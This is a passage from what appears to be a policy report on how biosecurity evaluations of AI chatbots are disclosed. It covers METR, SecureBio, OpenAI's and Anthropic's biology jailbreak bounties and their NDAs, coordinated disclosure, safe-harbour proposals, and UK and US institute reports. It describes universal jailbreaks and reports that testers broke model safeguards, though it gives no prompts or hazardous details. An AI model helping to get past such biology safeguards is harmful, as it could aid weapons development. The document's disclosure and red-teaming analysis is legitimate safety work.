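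METR can also afford to turn down a bad contract. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Donations fund METR, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. An individual consultant who turns down a contract loses the fee and perhaps the next invitation.

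SecureBio's results are also easier to publish than an individual's. Its benchmarks produce percentages, which it can publish without revealing the questions. An individual usually has only a few conversations to report, and the most alarming parts should not be published. SecureBio showed with its 22 hours of testing GPT-5.5 that testers can describe such conversations safely, but doing it well takes time, colleagues and a procedure for deciding what is hazardous.

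These advantages don't make METR or SecureBio as independent as a regulator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit.

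A promise of editorial freedom gives an evaluator little protection if the company can end the relationship. But so far Anthropic hasn't punished METR for criticism. In May 2026, METR published a review finding that one of Anthropic's risk assessments did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). By October, Anthropic had given METR more access than before. This is only one example, and Anthropic was under some pressure to show that it welcomed scrutiny.

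A lone expert could ask for some of the same terms. An expert doesn't need a security department to ask for review limited to trade secrets, a deadline for the developer's comments and the right to disclose that redactions affect a conclusion. The expert would be more likely to get these terms if several well-known biologists refused to work without them. A shared standard such as AEF-1 does roughly the same for organisations.

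The other option is to test models as part of an organisation. If Relman had done so, his findings might have appeared in a report that named the chatbot. But METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, so a researcher there who thought an official report was too favourable to a developer couldn't properly take the evidence to a newspaper either.

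## OpenAI's biology bug bounty

Biologists and security researchers who don't work for an evaluator such as SecureBio can apply to test OpenAI's safeguards through its biology bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The bounty rewards universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt that gets a model to answer many different questions its safeguards should block. OpenAI supplies the questions, so a participant doesn't have to be a biologist.

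### From ChatGPT Agent to a standing programme

The programme began on 17 July with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which was open to people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. OpenAI invited some testers from a vetted list and let others apply with a brief account of their track record and a 150-word plan. The top prize of $25,000 would go to the first participant who got ChatGPT Agent to answer ten chemical and biological questions with a single prompt. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success.

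Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5 but also required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Top reward |
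|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex Desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme that accepts applications at any time (OpenAI, 2026). It also raised the reward for GPT-5.5 to $50,000 for the remaining weeks of that round. OpenAI pays more for the worst ordinary security flaws, up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026). That figure is a maximum for exceptional findings, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how OpenAI values the two kinds of flaw.

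In the three earlier rounds, the NDA covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Participants in the permanent programme also sign an NDA, but the July announcement did not list what it covers. OpenAI does not appear to have published the agreement, which could contain exceptions or a time limit.

### What a participant may tell others

OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 when it opened the bounties for them. One of its published contracts lets outside assessors publish some results from versions on general sale, but the bounty rules include no such exception. A participant who gets a dangerous answer from a product that anyone can buy therefore has to keep quiet about it, while Kevin Esvelt could give his ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times*.

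Suppose a participant finds a prompt in August 2026 that gets past GPT-5.6's safeguards on every question. She reports it, OpenAI promises a repair, and in November the prompt still works. If her NDA is as broad as the earlier ones, she can't tell the public that the flaw exists, or that OpenAI promised to repair it, since the NDA also covers communications. David Relman could say that a company's added safeguards were insufficient, without naming the company, but she might break the bounty's rules by saying even that much.

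A participant may suspect that her prompt also works on Claude or Gemini. Warning Anthropic or Google would disclose a finding, so she would need OpenAI's permission first. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself, but it doesn't promise to in the bounty announcements. The announcements also contain no exception for regulators, though the law may protect some reports to the authorities regardless of the NDA.

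The same rules apply to participants who win nothing. In the first three rounds, OpenAI promised the full prize only for the first universal jailbreak, so someone who found a different one a day later might have earned nothing and still been unable to publish it. These terms suit academics poorly, because they need publications, and probably keep some capable people away.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any round, so outsiders don't know how many people took part, whether anyone won, or how long repairs took. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was doubling the GPT-5.5 prize with less than three weeks of testing left, which weakly suggests that nobody had yet won the only full prize. But the company may have decided to pay more than one winner, and an unclaimed prize could also mean that few skilled people had tried.

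### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has run bounties on similar safeguards since August 2024, when its *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including biology. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000. Both programmes tested safeguards that the company had not yet deployed. When the second ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved its participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of biology jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites.

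Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the current terms. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, so a second person who finds a different method can also be paid. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters. They sign an NDA, but may disclose that the programme exists and that they are taking part in it. Anthropic explains what participants may disclose more clearly than OpenAI does.

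Participants need permission to disclose nearly everything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Secrecy about a fixed jailbreak is harder to justify than secrecy about an unfixed one. The prompt may still work on another company's model, which is a reason to withhold it, but without permission participants can't even report that they found a flaw and that Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic, however, may publish whatever they submit.

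Anthropic has published some results. Its *Constitutional Classifiers*, an account of its safety filters, reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic followed this with a public challenge run with HackerOne, a bug bounty company. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chat interactions, and that four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks.

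Those numbers showed the public that determined people had broken the safeguards, without helping anyone do it again. OpenAI could publish the same kind of numbers at little risk. Anthropic was reporting on a prototype and a demonstration version, though, which is less embarrassing than reporting successful attacks on a product customers are using.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have argued for decades about what to do after finding a flaw in someone else's product. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes two main answers. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything immediately, which may let criminals use the flaw before anyone can fix it. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company privately and publishes after a delay.

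In a typical case, the researcher sends the company a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The company confirms the flaw, works out which versions it affects and writes a patch. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them prepare their patches together. Customers install the patch, and the researcher publishes the details. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the researcher usually has to keep the details confidential for 90 days, though the appropriate period varies and researchers still debate it.

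Publishing a flaw is useful even after the company knows about it. As Hall and colleagues point out, the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a malicious person may find it independently. Publication informs everyone affected, puts pressure on the company to repair the flaw and helps other designers avoid the same mistake. An agreed publication date also gives a slow company a reason to repair it sooner.

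Researchers report privately to OpenAI's biology bounty, but OpenAI has published no date after which they may speak publicly about their findings. The companies do not treat all flaws this way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that nine allowed public disclosure, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels for security vulnerabilities.

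### Does it carry over to biology?

A chatbot is easier to repair than ordinary software in one respect, because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change a filter for every customer at once, without waiting for them to install anything. But it is hard to know whether the repair worked. A filter may block the reported prompt and let through a reworded version, and a model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that this randomness makes harmful behaviour hard to pin down and therefore hard to fix.

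Some flaws can't be fixed because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer can withdraw an older model that it still runs itself, but it may not do so promptly, as the *Times* found with Claude.

A recent test by SecureBio suggests that developers can repair at least some biology safeguards quickly. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help getting past DNA sellers' checks. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. After the update, the model refused every such request, even without the filters. OpenAI released it on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December,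 naming the model but leaving out the hazardous details.

This process amounted to coordinated disclosure, although it was not called that, and it took less than six weeks from first access to publication. Customers were never exposed to this flaw, because versions with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout. A universal jailbreak in a product already on sale would be more urgent and perhaps harder to fix. But the example makes it difficult to argue that biology is too dangerous for anyone to publicly describe a flaw and how it was fixed.

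The larger difference from software is that a correct explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is just as useful after the chatbot has stopped giving it, whereas instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value to a criminal once everyone has installed the patch. The explanation should therefore stay out of public view even after any disclosure deadline has passed.

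Unlike the answer, the prompt contains no dangerous biology once the researcher removes the question. But it might work on other companies' models, so the researcher should withhold it until those companies have had time to test for it. Neither risk requires secrecy about the product's name, how serious the flaw was, when the researcher reported it or whether the developer fixed it. An NDA that covers all findings restricts these facts as tightly as the prompt.

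If a developer misses the deadline for fixing a software flaw, the researcher who found it can publish it and let the resulting alarm force a repair. Publishing a working biology jailbreak could contribute to mass casualties, and the developer knows that a responsible researcher won't do it. The researcher therefore has much less leverage to enforce a deadline.

One solution would be to give the full details to a government testing institute when the deadline passes and announce only that a named product has a serious unfixed flaw. The announcement would help attackers far less than the prompt would, and would warn hospitals, universities and other customers that the product's safeguards were not working.

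### Flaws that several models share

One jailbreak can work on models from several companies. Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher, explained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that flaws are often "transferable" between systems with similar training data or designs. Someone who finds such a flaw may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at the 2024 workshop that when a developer sells access to its model, a flaw affects every business that has built a product on it, and that AI researchers have no settled rules about which of them to notify.

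Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, said in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some people post their jailbreaks on social media, where anyone can use them. He said others tell only one company about a jailbreak that affects many, and some tell nobody because they fear losing their accounts.

Developers don't seem to make up for this by warning one another. In their 2026 survey, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. They suspect that competition discourages sharing. A company that warns a rival about a working jailbreak also admits that its own product is vulnerable, and the rival could use that to win customers.

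The survey could have missed private exchanges. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had sent its findings about worrying biological research to the affected AI companies, so developers can share findings when they want to. But a bounty participant can't find out whether OpenAI has shared her report unless OpenAI tells her. If all the leading chatbots have the same flaw, fixing only OpenAI's model might hardly make the public safer, since an attacker needs only one chatbot that still has it.

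### The safe harbour proposals

Someone who finds a biology jailbreak without joining a bounty avoids the NDA but lacks the company's permission to look for one. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues pointed out that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that uncovers dangerous answers. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was studying how its image generator copied existing images.

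They proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its released products in good faith. It would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would promise not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if it suspended one by mistake.

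In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. A researcher who broke these rules would lose the protection. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could use that power to punish critics. Meta and Anthropic were the sole judges under their policies at the time.

For biology, this would offer an alternative to the bounty. A virologist could test a commercially available chatbot, report a dangerous answer privately, and publish a careful account about three months later without signing anything. She would give up the prize money, and she would still be subject to criminal law because a company can only promise not to bring its own claims.

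An attacker can claim to be a researcher, which is a serious problem in biology because a request for dangerous information looks much the same whoever sends it. One person whom Anthropic banned over the chikungunya research returned within days. If Anthropic had to leave accounts open whenever someone claimed to be testing the safeguards, its bans would be nearly useless.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that universities, nonprofits or government bodies vet researchers in advance. These institutions would be responsible for misuse by anyone they approved, and the company could trace it through that person's access key. That seems workable for a virologist with a university post, but less so for the talented amateurs who find many jailbreaks. The proposal concedes that developers could also accept only friendly institutions. The legal promise not to sue is easier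 to defend than the technical promise not to suspend accounts, since a company can block a suspicious account immediately and still agree not to sue its owner if the research turns out to be genuine.

In 2025 Longpre, Appel and more than 30 other researchers extended the idea. They recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws, repeated the call for safe harbours, and proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. According to Stanford HAI, the centre would be a public clearinghouse for known flaws and for developers' efforts to address them. A researcher could then report a shared flaw once, and the public could see which companies had responded.

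A public list of unrepaired biology flaws would help attackers, so the center would have to delay some entries and omit hazardous details from every entry. Its private files would also need strong protection. Longpre and colleagues themselves warned in 2026 that a central collection of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities it protected.

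The US Copyright Office considered but did not grant an exemption for AI research, although it acknowledged the gap in legal protection. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that existing exceptions cover security research, but that other good-faith research on AI may still be legally risky. A chatbot's dangerous answer about biology isn't necessarily a security breach in the traditional sense, so a biologist who studies such answers can't be sure that the exceptions apply.

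The most practical result so far is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026 after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Users fill in one form, with as few as six required answers, and choose which developers, government agencies and incident databases to send the report to. They can also download the report without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy, which reduces the danger of storing reports in one place.

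The tool also allows anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 existing systems did. That could matter to someone like the Midwestern scientist who feared for his career. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the tool, but its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool lacks the public record of repairs that the Disclosure Coordination Center would keep.

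FLARE-AI would need a question about hazardous biology before biologists could safely rely on it. Near the start, the form asks whether a report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and directs those users to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material. Without a similar question about biology, a well-meaning scientist could send a dangerous transcript to a dozen organisations at once, when a description of the flaw would have been enough for most of them.

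## Government institutes and studies that do not name the models

A biologist who can't safely publish a dangerous transcript can still give it to a government institute that tests AI models. These institutes also run their own biology tests. But some of the public studies, both official and independent, don't name the models, and in at least one case the models were already in public use.

### RAND's attack-planning study

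*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by RAND in early 2024, tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for one of four invented scenarios, which involved groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot called LLM A, and one had the internet and a chatbot called LLM B.

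Four biology experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 on whether the biology could work, and four security experts used the same scale to score whether the attackers could carry out the operation. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, so its overall score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

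Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those written with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough for an attacker to use. But only four teams worked without a chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. An extra team of people skilled at getting past safeguards scored 5.24, the highest result. Mouton and colleagues attributed most of its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. The score may be slightly too high, because only four experts graded that plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

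The two chatbots seem to have disappointed their users for different reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so people went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. LLM A's result therefore partly reflected its safeguards, which its developer could have changed the following month. If readers had known which product LLM A was, they could have checked whether it still refused.

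In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Walsh (2024) criticised the omission of model names. Walsh argued that if evaluators identified the models they tested, other researchers could check whether a different model gave the same result, and policymakers could learn which kinds of model were more dangerous. Walsh also thought that RAND had overstated its finding by concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", since the teams had only written plans.

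OpenAI published a similar experiment at about the same time and named the model it tested, its own GPT-4, whereas the outside researchers had not named the two they tested. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to a statistical correction, without which the result would have been statistically significant. Walsh pointed out that people will suspect a conflict of interest when a company pays for a study of its own product, but that independent researchers may not be able to get unreleased or modified versions like the one OpenAI used.

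Mouton and colleagues limited their conclusion to models available in summer 2023 and recommended watching later ones. That was wise, because chatbots later helped novices substantially in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Although the models RAND tested are obsolete, a researcher who knew their names could still look up how LLM A and LLM B did on biology benchmarks and see how far today's models have surpassed them. Without the names, nobody outside the project can connect RAND's scores to later measurements.

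### Five models named after colours

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, published results for five models it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the public was already using all five. The models answered more than 600 unpublished questions on biology and chemistry. Human experts answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour per question.

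Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly worse, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. The institute also asked every model except Yellow harmful questions. Most of these models usually refused when asked plainly, but Green answered up to 28% of one set of questions. After a simple attack on the safeguards, all four models answered almost every question at least once in five tries.

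The colours let readers follow a model from one test to the next. Readers could see that Green was slightly weaker at science and the most likely to answer a harmful question without any trickery, but they couldn't find out whether they were using Green themselves. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was also unknown whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

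The institute sent each developer detailed findings about its own model but did not explain why it withheld the models' names from everyone else. It may have wanted to stay on good terms with companies that cooperated voluntarily, or to avoid embarrassing them while its methods were new. It can't have been protecting a product launch, since the models had already been released.

Hiding the names was avoidable. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports that named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and included results from biology tests.

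### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Its charts are not colour-coded, and most show only the best result so far. Models first outscored scientists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology questions in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts' average of 38%, or roughly 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models did almost 90% better than the experts.

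In one study, people without a scientific background used either a model or the internet alone to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, this ratio would mean that slightly more than half succeeded with a model.

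The institute also reported from internal studies that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures for people working without a model, and the most determined novices may have asked more questions. The findings sound more alarming than those of the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit for the core tasks. The institute said it hoped to release more of its results.

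This time the institute explained that it left out the names because it wanted to show trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but it did not present the names themselves as a hazard.

Its reason for not naming the models makes sense for the charts of scientific ability, because a minister who wants to know how quickly the best models are improving doesn't need to know which company was ahead in a given month.

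It works much less well for the safeguards, because the institute found that these differ a great deal between developers. When it tested two leading systems released six months apart, an expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute found a similar gap between recently released systems, and said that such differences usually depend on how much a company invests in its defences.

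That is a comparison of developers, even if the institute did not intend one, but without names it puts no public pressure on the company with the weak safeguards. As with David Relman's chatbot, the risk of helping attackers is a reason to delay naming the company until it has fixed them.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, naming the model and calling it one of the strongest it had tested on those tasks. Developers sometimes name the institute too, as OpenAI did when it reported the seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent. The institute therefore decides for each publication whether to name the model.

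Naming models could lose the institute access to them, because developers don't have to let it test their models. Kelly (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the two companies would reportedly not give the institute access to certain new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. There is no sign that the companies were punishing the institute for what it had published, but it depends on their goodwill, so it has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

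### What the American centre tests and publishes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, is responsible for this work in the United States. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026.

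*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, gives the main terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

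NIST expected the agreements to lead to voluntary product improvements and to give the government a clear understanding of what the models can do. The developer and the officials involved evidently see the evaluation results, but the announcement contains no mention of publishing them or of how many evaluations covered biology.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mainly on their performance, cost, security and censorship. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study leading Chinese models and publish its evaluations. CAISI could also test DeepSeek's models without a confidential agreement, because anyone can download them.

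CAISI has published some results for American models. Its DeepSeek report included scores for named products from OpenAI and Anthropic as a comparison. The results of tests under the agreements, in which a developer may have removed the safeguards, mostly stay private. Readers can therefore learn how an American product on sale compares with a Chinese rival, but not what government specialists found when they asked a version without safeguards about pathogens.

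Even this limited publication appears to have stopped. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) said in June that the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, confirmed that the centre was no longer publishing its research. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about it.

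There are good reasons to keep some results secret. For example, a hostile government could use a detailed report on a model's biological abilities to learn which model is worth stealing. But this wouldn't justify withholding reports that contain nothing more sensitive than a score and a date.

The centre is also in a weak position to resist pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's first director of 2026 lasted only days and the next a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

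Some people told the reporter that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worried that officials might change or soften its findings to please the industry. If the centre still published its results, outside scientists could compare them with their own tests and notice any that seemed suspiciously mild. Neither side can currently cite recent reports to prove its case.

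The White House has also kept its plans for future testing secret. It finalised a voluntary framework on 3 August 2026, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a test of hacking ability, so it may have little to do with biology.

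### What a private briefing can achieve

Scientists used test tubes in 2023 to brief White House officials on the biological risks of AI. Kevin Esvelt helped prepare the demonstration. In a private briefing, scientists can include details that would be too dangerous to publish, and officials can question them about the evidence. Physical objects may also hold a busy official's attention better than a table of benchmark scores.

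In October of that year President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Mouton and colleagues, it required the companies deploying the most advanced systems to test whether anyone could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the federal government. The companies did not have to tell the public. Outsiders can't easily judge how much, if at all, the demonstration contributed to the order.

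A demonstration is weaker evidence than a trial. It can convince people that something is possible without showing how much more the chatbot helped than a web search would have, or whether someone without the presenters' training could have done the same. The officials could ask about both at the time, but everyone else has to trust that they did.

A private warning may also fail to get a problem fixed. Three years later, *New York Times* reporters could still get ChatGPT to discuss the virus behind the demonstration. This doesn't prove that anyone ignored the warning, since discussing a virus is very different from explaining how to make a weapon. But it gives the public reason to ask what happened after the briefing.

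Regular private reporting has clearer benefits than a single briefing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the AI Security Institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and institutes abroad, and that developers use them to strengthen their safeguards. An institute can ask rival models the same dangerous questions and tell each company how its model did. With the right clearances, its staff could also check a model's advice against classified experiments. Ruth Hale, who couldn't tell the reporter in the earlier example whether the chatbot's shortcut would work, might be able to tell these staff.

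The public still can't judge whether the government responded sensibly. If an institute warns a minister that a popular chatbot gives useful advice on weapons, and the minister does nothing, voters won't know there was anything to object to. They also can't tell an institute that found no serious problems from one that barely looked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions alone, without evidence they can verify. The same argument applies to a government's assurances about those systems.

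### The institutes' own advice on naming models

The British and American institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include Canada, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In 2026 Canada's institute wrote guidance for the network on what evaluators should disclose, and the Canadian innovation ministry (ISED) published it.

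ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. Evaluators should identify the model, its version and any settings that could affect the result, so others can repeat the test or decide whether it applies to them. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer. AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, also favours telling readers about limits on an evaluator's independence.

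The guidance also calls for a range of uncertainty beside each score. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on a similar set. Another model that scored 87 might therefore be no better. If an institute worries that naming models will produce unfair rankings, it can print these ranges next to the names.

Some material should stay private, including dangerous questions and answers, ways to get past safeguards, and test questions that developers could use to train their next model. ISED suggests that evaluators decide what to share based on who will receive it. For a biology test, the advice is roughly as follows.

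| Information | Public | Trusted institutions | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score and its uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the evaluator wrote and checked the questions | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous questions and answers | No | After vetting, if they need them | After vetting, if it needs them |
| A working jailbreak | No | Yes, securely | Yes, securely |

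The guidance does not list the model's name among the things to withhold. If the Trends Report had followed this advice, it would have named the system that took ten minutes to break and left out the method. The guidance does tell evaluators to consider what readers could infer from each disclosure. That might justify delaying the name of a system that is so easy to break, but not omitting names from a chart of exam scores.

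The guidance is a blog post by one member and is not binding. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it "a case for maximum transparency" and lists it separately from the network's first formal document on best practice. That document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out red teaming, expert assessments and uplift trials, the kinds of work that biologists like Relman do.

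Canada's institute also recommends that evaluators use a reporting template, and gives one written by CAISI as an example. CAISI could fill in that template for each of its 40 or more evaluations, leave out the hazardous parts and publish the rest. But Canada's institute only gives guidance on how to write a public report, and doesn't ask any institute to publish one.

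## The 2025 study of DNA order screening

A study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025 used this kind of tiered sharing. The researchers withheld part of their data because it could help an attacker, but they named the companies they had worked with. The case gives some idea of how much secrecy a biological hazard alone requires.

The hazard concerned companies that make DNA to order. Many of them check both the customer and the requested sequence, because the DNA could encode a toxin or part of a virus. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, where competitors agree on how to screen orders. Screening has been largely voluntary in the United States for decades, according to the article *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

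Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether open-source AI tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that DNA screening software would miss. The software could not reliably detect them, so the team developed and distributed patches that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to still work. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that the study used about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, and that the patched software missed about 3% of variants.

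The researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) began with the claim that AI could easily get around the checks, though by then the consortium's members had known about the patches for more than a year.

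### Who learned of the flaw, and when

The project began in autumn 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Horvitz and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, produced thousands of variants of ricin, a well-known toxin, as computer files. They took these to the heads of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and both companies' software missed them. (The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, put the number of companies at four.)

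Horvitz and Wittmann then showed a short paper to a few trusted people, including US officials. Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official at the time, advised them not to distribute it. One official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the term for a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle such flaws, and the team adopted a version of the coordinated disclosure that software researchers use. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. Telling such a person reveals little, and the team needed skilled help. The rule doesn't cover motive, so the team still had to judge whom it could trust.

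On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had patched the flaw within a week or two. The team then worked confidentially for ten months to find out whether a patch designed around ricin would also be effective for other toxins and for viral proteins.

| Date | Who learned of it | What they received |
|---|---|---|
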